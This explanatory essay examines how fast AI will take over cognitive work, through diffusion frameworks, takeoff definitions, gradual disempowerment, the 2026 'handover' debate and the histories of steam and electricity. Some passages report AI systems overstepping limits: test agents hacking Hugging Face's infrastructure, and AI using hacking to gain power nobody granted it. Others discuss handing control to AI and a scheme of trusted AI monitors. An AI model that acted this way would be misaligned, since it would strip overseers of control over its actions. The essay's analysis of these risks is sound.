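# The shift of cognitive work from people to AI: framings, historical analogies and the dispute over its pace

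## What is passing from people to machines, and what "gradual" and "rapid" mean

Cognitive work is work whose main input is thinking, such as research, writing, programming, analysis and management. Until recently, people did almost all of it. Engines took over hauling and lifting, and computers took over arithmetic, but people still had to read contracts and work out why programs crashed. Artificial intelligence (AI) is changing this, above all through large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can answer questions, draft documents and write code. Most people in the debate expect such systems to take on a growing share of cognitive work, but they disagree about the pace. Some expect the change to take decades, as electrification did, and others expect most of it within a few years. They disagree partly about facts and partly because they use "AI can do this", "slow"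 and "fast" in several senses without noticing.

Cognitive power is how much useful thinking a group of people or machines can do in a given time. It depends on how many thinkers there are, how fast they work and how good their thinking is. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) measures AI research effort as the number of human researchers, working remotely, needed to make an equal contribution. It estimates that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. For AI, the hardware available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year. (GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens, or word fragments, in late 2022; under three years later a better model cost about $0.04.) Multiplying these two trends gives an AI workforce that grows 25-fold a year, even with no gain in ability.

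That figure is a growth rate, and the starting level matters just as much. A million copies of a system that can't design a good experiment can't do the work of one researcher who can. MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the rate from the point where AI effort matches human effort, and much of the dispute is about when, or whether, the world will reach that point.

### What AI can do, what people use it for, and who decides

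Someone who says "AI now does legal research" may mean that an AI system can do it, that many lawyers use such a system, or that nobody checks the result before it goes to court. Any of these can be true without the others.

The gap between ability and use is the easiest to measure. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, compared the two for about 800 American occupations in a report on the labor market. It measured ability with ratings from 2023, which give a task 1 if a language model alone could at least double the speed of the work, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. It measured use from its own traffic, counting a task as covered if Claude did enough of it in work settings, with full weight for automated use and half weight where Claude only assisted a person. Computing and mathematical occupations scored 94% on ability and 33%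 on use. One task with a top ability rating, authorizing drug refills, did not appear in the traffic. Anthropic lists legal constraints, the need for particular software, human checking, and the models' limits as likely reasons for such gaps.

The direction of the gap is more reliable than its size. The figure for use covers only Claude, so it misses people who work with rival systems, and counting assistance at half weight lowers it further. But the ability ratings may also be too low, because models have improved a good deal since 2023. People often quote such percentages as if "could double the speed of a task" meant the same as "could do the task alone", but it is a much weaker claim.

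Control over decisions is harder to measure. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes a future in which people and organizations keep control even when AI is far more advanced than today, and a growing part of people's jobs is controlling AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, so in their view greater cognitive ability does not by itself give a person or a machine authority. The essay *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on their work, explains the distinction by noting that modern humans have far more control over their surroundings than their distant ancestors did, with nearly the same genes.

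Authority can still shift without anyone choosing to move it. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how technology made it cheap to file debt-collection suits in American courts. The number of suits rose from 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013, and some overwhelmed state courts began to leave cases to court assistants. The assistants were human, but the same pressure could lead courts to leave decisions to software.

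### From a new model to a changed profession

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a technical advance to its social effects into stages. Invention is developing new methods, such as large language models. Innovation is developing products that use them. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider process in which working routines, organizations, laws and habits change around it. Writers divide the sequence slightly differently. Narayanan, in slides for the World Bank, treats early adoption and later adaptation as two parts of diffusion. Paul Ohm (2026), in a review for the legal site Jotwell, uses three stages and gives an example from law: a new version of a language model is an invention, a research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion means persuading large numbers of law firms to use the tool.

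The example is worth following through, because something different sets the speed at each step.

Ideas, computing hardware and data limit how quickly laboratories can train better models, but improvements can come within months of each other. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, passed the bar exam, reportedly with a score in the top tenth of candidates. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the exam rewards recall of legal knowledge, which is what language models do best, and has little to do with the skills lawyers need in practice.

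Next, a software company builds the model into a product that lawyers can rely on. Curl and colleagues argue that better models have not yet produced more reliable legal products, because fitting AI into working routines and teaching people to use it takes time. The law is also an obstacle. American states forbid people without a license to practice law, and the status of AI tools under these rules is unclear. LegalZoom, a company that automates routine legal documents, faced lawsuits or demands from regulators over such rules in Missouri, North Carolina, California and New Jersey between 2011 and 2024. Most states also restrict who may share in legal fees, which makes it harder to finance new kinds of legal business.

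Then a firm has to decide to use the tool. This could be the quickest step if the partners are keen. But many firms bill by the hour, and a tool that halves the hours spent on a motion also halves the bill unless the firm changes how it charges.

Suppose it does, and its competitors follow. Clients want a dispute settled or a deal closed, and in litigation that depends on being better than the other side. If both sides can draft twice as many motions, both may do so, and the client ends up paying for more work with the same result. Curl and colleagues see a precedent in discovery, the stage at which the parties to a suit exchange documents. The average litigation costs that Fortune 200 companies reported for their larger cases rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008, even though digital search should have made discovery cheaper. They acknowledge that the evidence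 is thin, and it does not establish that digital documents caused the rise. The last limit they describe is human reading speed, since a judge still has to decide the case and a client still has to understand the contract, however fast a machine wrote it.

Institutions can change this last stage in either direction. Arizona and Utah both loosened their rules on who may own a business that provides legal services, and both had access to the same AI models between 2022 and 2025. Arizona kept its looser rules, and the number of businesses it authorized grew from 19 to 136 over that period. Utah tightened its requirements again, and its number fell from 39 to 11.

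Law is a favorable case for anyone who expects slow diffusion, because it has licensing, opponents who can match each other's tools, and a strong demand for human judgment. Part of this argument does not apply to estate planning, which involves no opponent. Two of the three people who wrote the law paper also created the framework it applies, so the paper illustrates the framework more than it tests it.

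The stages also feed back into one another, since faults in products send researchers back to the methods. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts two extremes in how long this takes. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed about three hours of self-play to surpass every human at chess. Self-driving cars took two decades because each improvement needed trials on real roads. If most cognitive work is like driving, invention has to wait for diffusion. But a laboratory could get very far ahead of the outside world if much of the work is like chess, with quick and automatic feedback. Programming is the most commonly suggested candidate for this kind of work.

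### Three meanings of "slow"

Much of the vocabulary of pace comes from debates about takeoff, the period between AI of roughly human ability and AI far beyond it. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured this period from when a machine reaches human level to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best human experts in almost every field. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries, according to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of the chapter. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one, partly because he expected AI systems to begin improving themselves. *Superintelligence 6* expresses doubt about this. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that the criteria for saying a takeoff has happened are generally ambiguous.

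In *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano (2018) defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output completes a doubling over four years before the first one-year doubling begins, and likewise an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year one. He expected a slow takeoff because he thought somebody would build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI before anybody built the real thing, and the worse version would already transform the economy.

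Narayanan and Kapoor mean something else again when they write that transformative effects will come "on the timescale of decades". They are timing the whole passage from methods to a changed economy. On these definitions alone, a laboratory could go from human-level AI to superintelligence in a year, a moderate takeoff for Bostrom, while courts and hospitals took thirty years to reorganize. (Narayanan and Kapoor would not accept the example, since they reject fast takeoff and consider superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, incoherent.)

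A little arithmetic shows how far apart these meanings are. If output grows at a yearly rate $g$, the time it takes to double is

$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+g)}.$$

At 3% a year, roughly the recent growth rate of the world economy, output doubles in about 23 years. To double in four years, it must grow by about 19% a year, since $2^{1/4} \approx 1.19$. Over a decade, an economy growing at 3% a year becomes about a third larger, while one growing at 19% becomes between five and six times as large. Christiano's "slow" takeoff therefore includes at least four years in which the world economy grows, on average, about six times as fast as it does now. An AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French research center, describes this kind of takeoff as "by no means" slow.

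A slow takeoff might not look slow while it is happening. The short post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* assumes that AI can replace people perfectly, so total output is human output plus AI output. In the table below, human output stays at 100 and AI output triples every year.

| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
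| 1 | 100 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 100 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 100 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 100 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Between year 0 and year 4 the total almost doubles, and a little ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling. The first one-year doubling comes immediately afterward, so this takeoff narrowly counts as slow by Christiano's test. Yet in year 2 the economy is growing at 7%, which would feel like a good boom, and three years later it is more than three times as large. This result depends heavily on the assumption that AI can perfectly replace people. If some tasks still need people, growth will be slower.

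Some of the confusion comes from the word "slow". According to *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, people in this debate often use it to mean smooth, without a sudden jump. A smooth takeoff may well arrive sooner than a jumpy one. Expectations have also changed. According to *Lab vs. Life*, most people would have considered "decades" quite fast before ChatGPT launched in late 2022.

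How fast AI systems become more capable and how fast society then changes are separate questions. Rapid gains on a test of AI systems are evidence about capability, but may reveal little about how soon a court will change its procedures. Slow uptake among law firms is likewise weak evidence that the models have stopped improving. Knowing what a system can do is also not enough to predict what people will do with it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor observe that AI companions surprised most observers, while the manipulation of elections by AI, which many had expected soon, had not materialized when they wrote.

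## Ways of describing the shift

How people describe AI shapes much of their argument about the pace of the shift before they look at the evidence. Someone who sees AI as a tool will look to earlier tools to judge the pace. Someone who sees it as millions of new workers will ask how fast their number is growing, and someone who sees it as a new species may doubt that any past technology is a useful guide.

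Few people who use these descriptions say what would prove them wrong, so most of the last column below is inferred from their arguments.

| Description | What changes | Who is in control | Timescale | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal technology | People gain a powerful tool | People and organizations | Decades | AI takes over high-stakes work soon after it becomes able to do it |
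| New workforce | Expert labor becomes almost unlimited | The companies and governments that run the systems | A few years | Systems that pass expert tests keep failing at long projects |
| Smooth growth | Intelligence becomes cheap and plentiful | People, if the systems do what people want | The 2030s | Progress jumps suddenly, or stalls |
| Cultural technology | People gain a new way to use what others know | Whoever owns and organizes the technology | None stated | AI systems learn mainly from their own experiments |
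| New species | AI takes humanity's place | AI systems | Soon after superintelligence | Very capable systems show no lasting goals of their own |
| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions stop needing people | In the end, perhaps nobody | Years or decades | People keep their incomes and political influence after AI does most of the work |

### A tool that stays under control

When Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a normal technology in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they are describing AI as it is now, predicting how it will develop in the foreseeable future, and recommending how people should treat it. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term includes technologies with major effects. Those effects can be hard to predict. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario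 *AI 2027*, who in 2021 published a forecast of the years up to 2026. His predictions about the technology were remarkably accurate, but he has conceded that he got the social effects largely wrong.

Narayanan defended the position in October in *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), a podcast interview on The Ezra Klein Show about whether AI is a kind of alien mind or similar enough to past technologies that people can draw on their experience with those. According to the guide, many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, so an AI could not remove them just by improving its own design.

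These limits hold only while people keep them in place. A firm that gives a system its passwords and a budget has removed several of them. A system can also use some cognitive skills, most obviously hacking, to get around the limits and gain power that nobody granted it. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's test agents hacked parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and exposed its internal infrastructure, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

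A common complaint about the essay is that "normal" could describe any outcome. If electricity was normal, then so is a technology that reorganizes the entire economy. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this. In the guide, they reduce their thesis to the causal claim that AI affects society when people deploy it, and that deployment gives people many opportunities to shape the effects. They acknowledge that many readers find this almost tautological, and reply that the claim is very weak and that anyone who accepts it already shares their view.

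But the weak claim, that benefits and harms come only with deployment, doesn't imply that deployment will take decades. Someone could accept the claim and still expect deployment to take three years. The forecast of decades needs further evidence about diffusion, and it could turn out to be wrong. In the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also made predictions intended as tests, for instance that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

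Audrey Watters, who writes about education technology, makes a different objection in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026). She accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor were trying to counter hype, including claims that superintelligence is about to destroy humanity. But she thinks that presenting AI as the latest in a long line of technologies implies that technology can only move in one direction, which people then call progress. She draws on the historian David Noble, whose *Forces of Production* traces factory automation in postwar America to particular scientific, corporate and military interests. On this account, powerful people chose that form of automation, and others could have refused it. Watters also denies that AI works as advertised, but her argument doesn't depend on this, because people can refuse even a technology that works.

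Narayanan and Kapoor had already rejected technological determinism, the idea that a technology determines its own social effects, and their framework allows for schools that don't use AI. This answers part of the objection. But Watters is also concerned with how the word "normal" affects an audience, and people who hear that wide adoption is the normal course of events may never consider refusing to use AI.

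### A workforce, or one smooth curve

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks of AI as labor. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter": millions of copies of a system that is more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works many times faster than a person, and can carry out tasks that take days or weeks. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he asks the reader to imagine such a country, with about 50 million inhabitants, appearing around 2027. He thinks a security official would tell a head of state that it might be "the single most serious national security threat we've faced in a century" (quoted in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, 2026, from Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI companies).

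Amodei calls AI "a general labor substitute for humans", which is where the workforce description differs most from the idea of a tool. A weaver who lost work to a power loom could look for a job that looms couldn't do. If AI is a general substitute, a worker who retrains may find that AI has been improving at the new job too.

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* lists several things that would slow even a very intelligent workforce, including the time experiments take, missing data, and laws. He expects intelligence to find ways around many of them over time, so his disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is largely about how long that would take. The metaphor of a workforce can't settle that question. It also makes it easy to overlook that copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, whereas fifty million people make different mistakes and can catch one another's.

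Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025. He wrote that the takeoff had already begun, but that people would experience it as a series of manageable steps. He described progress as a single smooth curve that looks vertical ahead and flat behind. He expected agents that do real cognitive work in 2025, systems that reach new insights in 2026, and perhaps robots that do useful physical tasks in 2027. He expected intelligence and energy to become abundant in the 2030s.

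"Gentle" here describes how the change feels. People do get used to new abilities quickly, but smooth change can still be fast, and courts, schools and tax systems may not keep up. Altman now says more about the danger. In November 2026 he said that if companies and governments treat the next four years as they treated the last four, "that would be very bad" (Business Today, *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*).

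### A library or a species

Amodei and Altman both speak of AI as something that thinks. Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans reject this in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025). In their view, a large model is a way for people to use information that other people have accumulated, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. The price of wheat similarly summarizes information about thousands of harvests and buyers in one number, which a baker can act on without knowing any farmers.

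Sahay (2026), in *Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)*, compares these summaries to a "lossy JPG", an image file that keeps the general picture but loses detail. This raises political questions that have little to do with superintelligence, such as whose knowledge goes into the summary and who decides what to leave out. Farrell and Abraham Newman have written about how states can use central networks for coercion, as the United States has done with the SWIFT banking system. If a few companies ran the models through which everyone else gets information, they would hold a similar position.

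Scientific discoveries by AI are somewhat hard to reconcile with this description, because a system that finds results that aren't in any book seems unlike a library. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, an article for Axios, Mills (2026) reports that an Anthropic breakthrough on a famous mathematical problem prompted much discussion in November 2026. But Farrell holds that markets and bureaucracies also "go beyond the knowledge and decisions of individual people", and a market does find prices that nobody knew beforehand. So a new proof doesn't refute the view. Systems that learned mostly from their own experiments, and made little use of what people had written, would be much harder to reconcile with it.

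At the other extreme, some people describe AI as a new species that will succeed humanity, and a few of them welcome this. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, cites Ginevra Lily Davis's essay "The Silicon Man", which suggests that creating our successors may be humanity's purpose. Elon Musk has long said that superintelligence would leave people "like pet Labradors". He has also called its spread to the stars a success for humanity as its "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the operating system. Teslo doesn't think this position is common.

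Critics usually object that calling AI a species assumes, without proof, that it has agency. A species has its own interests, competes and reproduces, while a language model has abilities but may or may not have lasting goals. Narayanan and Kapoor think that treating AI as a humanlike intelligence is neither accurate at present nor useful for understanding its effects on society. The psychologist Steven Pinker makes the related point that any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

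In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander replies that he needs a much simpler premise, which is that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, and that later models will be more intelligent again and will eventually overtake people. This is a reasonable answer, since one can rank systems by intelligence without a perfect theory of intelligence. It still leaves out agency, because a system could be cleverer than any person and have no goals. The attack on Hugging Face is some evidence that current systems can pursue goals their makers didn't approve, although a break-in during a test is far from a lasting interest in survival or power.

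### How people could lose influence without any sudden event

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann and colleagues, describes how people could lose control without a hostile species or a sudden jump. Its premise is that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to repeat them. If AI takes over these roles, institutions can carry on, and even flourish, while responding less and less to what people want.

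In the economy, the shift begins with an ordinary decision by a firm to replace some of its staff with AI because AI is cheaper. Its rivals do the same to keep up. People still manage the firm, but at some point waiting for their approval becomes the slowest step. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, considers where this could lead in OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay that gives his own views and not the company's. He imagines a business whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than any human competitor, including those who use AI as an assistant. Its managers and owners then have a powerful incentive to hand control to the AI. If this happens everywhere, wages become a small part of total income, so people's spending has less influence on what firms produce. Ball suggests that the market may come to serve the demands of machines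 as much as those of people, or more.

Culture could follow a similar path. Until recently, stories, arguments and jokes spread only through people, who dropped many of the ones that bored or harmed them. AI first helps people write, and later does much of the writing. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, recalls looking forward to a talk, then seeing slides full of words that Claude had obviously written for the speaker. AI also chooses, summarizes and explains what people read. Once machines write a large share of what other machines read, ideas can spread widely without appealing to many people, and they can change faster than people can judge them.

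The state depends on people for money, administration and force. In Astral Codex Ten's *Against Against Handover* (2026), Alexander argues that officials who would like to be tyrants can't get away with it because they need workers to run the economy and soldiers to run the army, and both groups believe in democratic rule. AI could replace both. Tax revenue could come from automated firms, and software could do the work of officials. Citizens might still vote, but a government that ignored the result would have less to fear from strikes or mutiny. Political scientists have made a similar argument about states funded by oil revenue, which have less need to bargain with taxpayers.

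The three processes reinforce one another. People normally use laws to correct markets and public opinion to correct laws, and money influences both. If people lose influence in all three areas at once, they can't use one to correct the others.

All of this could happen slowly. If an organization handed over 5% of its remaining human decisions every year, people would still make 95% of the decisions after one year, about half after thirteen or fourteen years, and about a fifth after thirty. The rate is invented, but any steady rate gives a curve of this shape. Hardly anyone would call the first year's change a crisis, but a slow shift isn't necessarily harmless. Narayanan and Kapoor see gradual change as a chance for institutions to adapt. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, those same institutions are losing their reasons to care what people want.

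Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI, but their expectation addresses this only if the people in those jobs have real control. An employee who approves a thousand machine decisions a day may have only nominal control over them.

Ball rejects the outcome he describes and argues that those who believe in it have overestimated its speed. He told an audience at Harvard that someone who held this view five or ten years ago and heard a description of today's AI would have predicted much more joblessness than there is. This is a fair point about pace, but low unemployment is weaker evidence about where the process ends, because people can lose bargaining power while they keep their jobs. Ball admits that he could be wrong. According to The Harvard Crimson, he said that "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window" if autonomous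 AI companies begin to beat human competitors.

### Whether people should hand over control deliberately

Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of control that nobody chooses. In the autumn of 2026, people in the AI industry began to argue openly about whether humanity should give up control deliberately. They call this "handover", which means giving AI systems the final say over important decisions, possibly including how to govern.

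Alexander defends handover and separates it from successionism, the view that AI should take over even at humanity's expense. Supporters of handover want human interests to come first and think that well-designed AI rulers might serve them better. Alexander sees the state as a service provider. If robots can collect trash more safely than people, cities will use them, and he sees no reason in principle to treat legislators differently. He discusses five versions, from weakest to strongest. In the weakest, military AIs are loyal to democracy, so no president or general can use them for a coup. In the second, voters may elect an AI as president. In the third, every citizen has an AI representative that studies legislation and votes as the citizen would with more time and knowledge, and the citizen can overrule it. In the fifth, a godlike AI arranges the world as it sees fit.

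These versions differ greatly in what people could take back. A citizen can overrule a representative, and voters can remove a president if the constitution still works, but nobody could remove the godlike AI. Alexander's comparison with trash collection works best where people can cancel the service.

Teslo concentrates on the strong versions. She doubts that anyone could establish that such an AI was benevolent, and asks where most of humanity would get a chance to consent. Three weeks after moving to San Francisco, she reports that an employee of a large AI company told her he did not prefer rule by AI but could see no other option after superintelligence. Ball calls this belief the "silent consensus" and says people share it because they think AI rule is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites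 Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports handover. A personal estimate can't establish how common the view is, and this one may include people who merely expect handover as well as those who want it.

The dispute became public on November 25, 2026, when Mills reported that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Mills cited unnamed sources, an old company slide with the phrase "utopia ruled by god in a box", and Amodei's remarks. In February, for example, Amodei had said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI.

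Amodei replied the same day in a statement that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* (2026) prints at length. He calls governance by AI "a terrible idea". He writes that defenders of autocracy have always promised better and faster decisions, and that even if they were right, people should not give up legitimacy and self-determination for efficiency. He thinks the same argument applies "word for word" to AI.

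He treats the automation of particular tasks as a separate matter, and his view of it is mixed. He would like AI to design cancer drugs and write software, and expects it to save many lives. But he also gives reasons for restraint:

- AI that builds its successors with too little supervision may improve faster than people can control.
- Some deployments may cost so many jobs that society should slow or stop them.
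- People may be unable to trust AI's work on alignment, the research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend.
- People may prefer to do some things themselves even when AI does them better.

Amodei also accuses some rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with Amodei about the slogans.

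The distinction between governing and doing tasks is useful but hard to draw in practice. A robot that performs surgery is doing a task, while a system that decides which patient gets the next kidney is exercising a kind of authority, yet both are "life-critical". In his statement, Amodei defends his earlier remark about autonomous weapons but doesn't explain the one about life-critical cases. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) points out that he also doesn't say where the limit on self-improvement should lie. Anthropic states in its stock market filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, and that each version speeds up the development of the next. A long series of sensible decisions about tasks could lead to the result that Kulveit and colleagues describe, even if nobody ever votes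 for government by AI.

Other critics object to who is deciding. The newsletter Obsolete argues that a democratic process would begin by asking whether to build technology that replaces human labor at all, and that Amodei has already answered that question for everyone. It accepts that machines might reasonably take over some decisions, but argues that individuals delegating particular choices is very different from a small group of technologists permanently making the choice for everyone else.

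In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Altman, his co-founder Greg Brockman and OpenAI write that AI should "maximize human empowerment". They treat this aim as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, a notable concession from a company trying to build it. According to Business Today, Altman and Brockman also recognize that competition could produce a gradual handover, which could be accidental or intentional.

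Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, doubts that any of the companies can keep such promises. He accepts that Amodei's denial matches his other public statements. But in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026) he argues that every known alternative to handover is worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligence. His example is a proposal by Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, that people use AI systems they trust to monitor the others, so that no untrusted system becomes powerful enough to endanger the world. Mowshowitz considers it an excellent post of its kind, but notes that the scheme would need a cap on how fast AI progresses, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

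## The record of steam, electricity and computers

The forecast that AI will take decades to change society rests mainly on the history of earlier general-purpose technologies, meaning technologies that spread across most of the economy, keep improving and prompt further inventions. The usual examples are steam, electricity and computers, and Narayanan and Kapoor rely heavily on their history. In all three cases, productivity picked up long after the first working machines appeared. But the delays had different causes, some of which apply to AI much better than others.

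### Measuring what a technology added

Economic historians mostly use a method called growth accounting. It assumes that output $Y$ depends on capital $K$ (machines and buildings), labor $L$, and a term $A$ for how much people get out of both. The growth of $A$, or total factor productivity, is whatever growth remains after subtracting the contributions of capital and labor:

$$\frac{\Delta A}{A} = \frac{\Delta Y}{Y} - s_K\frac{\Delta K}{K} - s_L\frac{\Delta L}{L}$$

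Here $s_K$ and $s_L$ are the shares of national income that go to capital and labor. Because $A$ is a remainder, it includes new knowledge, better organization and any mistakes in the data.

*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) estimates a technology's contribution to labor productivity growth by adding the effect of workers having more of the new equipment to the effect of rising efficiency in the industry that supplies the technology. Each effect is a growth rate multiplied by its weight in the economy. Between 1850 and 1870, British railway capital per worker grew by 5.9% a year and railway profits equaled 2.1% of GDP, which gives 0.12 percentage points. Productivity within the railways grew by 3.5% a year and their output equaled 4% of GDP, which gives another 0.14. Railways therefore added about 0.26 points a year to British labor productivity growth. Because of this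 weighting, a technology can improve very quickly and still add little to national growth while its share of the economy is small.

If Britain had not built railways, investors would have put their money into something else, perhaps canals, so the method does not measure how much slower the economy would have grown. It also misses gains in other industries.

### Steam had to become a good technology first

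James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. Water power stayed cheaper for many purposes, and steam did not match it in Britain until 1830, when each supplied about 160,000 horsepower. Crafts estimates that steam contributed very little to annual British labor productivity growth throughout the classic industrial revolution.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
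| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

The working paper puts the peak about 80 years after Watt's invention, while the published version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004), puts it about a hundred years after. The two figures roughly match the beginning and end of the peak period.

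The early engines ran at low pressure and burned a lot of coal. In a Lancashire textile mill, a horsepower of steam cost £20.40 a year in both 1800 and 1830. High-pressure engines made economic sense in such mills only after the invention of a better boiler in the early 1840s. Engineers worked much harder on high pressure after 1850, when the theory of heat explained why it saved fuel. The yearly cost had fallen to £8 by 1870 and £4 by 1910.

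A large part of steam's delay was therefore a wait for a better steam engine. Many mill owners were right to keep the water wheel, though people sometimes cite the eighty years as if the owners had been slow to adopt a machine that was already good. In Narayanan and Kapoor's terms, much of the delay was slow invention, so it is weak evidence about how long diffusion takes once a technology works well.

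Steam's contribution was small, but Crafts (2004), in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, finds that technological change as a whole accounted for the entire acceleration of British labor productivity.

### Factories had to be rebuilt around electricity

Electrification is a better test of slow diffusion. The economist Paul David made the example famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), which compared the computer with the dynamo, a machine that generates electricity. Economists were puzzled at the time that computers had done so little for productivity. Thomas Edison introduced central generating stations in the early 1880s, and factories began to drive machines with electric motors soon afterward. Yet in 1899 electric light had reached only 3% of American homes, and motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. Both shares took roughly two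 more decades to reach 50%.

Three other accounts give more detail on how the change in factories unfolded: Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999), and David's *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000).

| Year | Electric share of power for driving machinery in American factories |
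|---|---|
| 1889 | Under 0.5% |
| 1899 | Just under 5% |
| 1904 | 11% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1919 | Just over 50% |
| 1929 | About 78% |

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole network turned all day, even when few machines were in use. If a shaft broke, work stopped in an entire room.

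The first factory owners to electrify usually replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and left the shafts, belts and machines in place. In some textile mills, a single motor drove more than a thousand looms. The change might bring steadier power and a smaller coal bill, but fuel for power made up only 0.5% to 3% of a product's cost, according to Devine. Even the improved system that came next typically saved only 20% to 25% of the coal, so a firm at the top of both ranges would have cut its total costs by about 0.75%. In 1891, electricity still cost large plants more than steam did.

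The improved system was group drive, in which each group of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady used 43 motors to turn about a mile of shafting. One department could work overtime without turning the shafts in the others. A factory could also have wings, because belts no longer had to carry power around corners.

Finally, manufacturers gave each machine its own motor, an arrangement engineers called unit drive. Together, the separate motors often needed five to seven times the capacity of one shared motor, because each had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. But once the shafts were gone, owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials moved straight from one step to the next. Overhead cranes could run anywhere, and buildings could be lighter and have a single story. The US Government Printing Office added forty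 presses without enlarging its floor.

In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarized manufacturers' reports of getting 20 or 30% more output from the same floor space, machines and workers. A superintendent at the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power. These were enthusiasts speaking at engineering meetings, so a typical factory may have gained less. Still, well-informed people knew about the main benefit nearly twenty years before it showed up in national statistics.

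Most factories, then, already had the knowledge they needed. But David and Wright argue that their owners had plants built for steam that still worked, and scrapping them rarely paid. Electricity from the regional utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914, partly because new state regulation let companies build large networks without having to meet each town's demands. The investment boom of the 1920s then paid for new factories. Some owners never rebuilt. Devine mentions a shoe factory in Maine where an electric motor was still turning line shafts in 1962.

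The large gains came in the 1920s. Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, after about three decades of growth below 1% a year. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups. According to a table in an earlier report by Devine, *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, output per hour of labor rose by 72% over the decade. Output per unit of capital rose by 52%, after falling for forty years.

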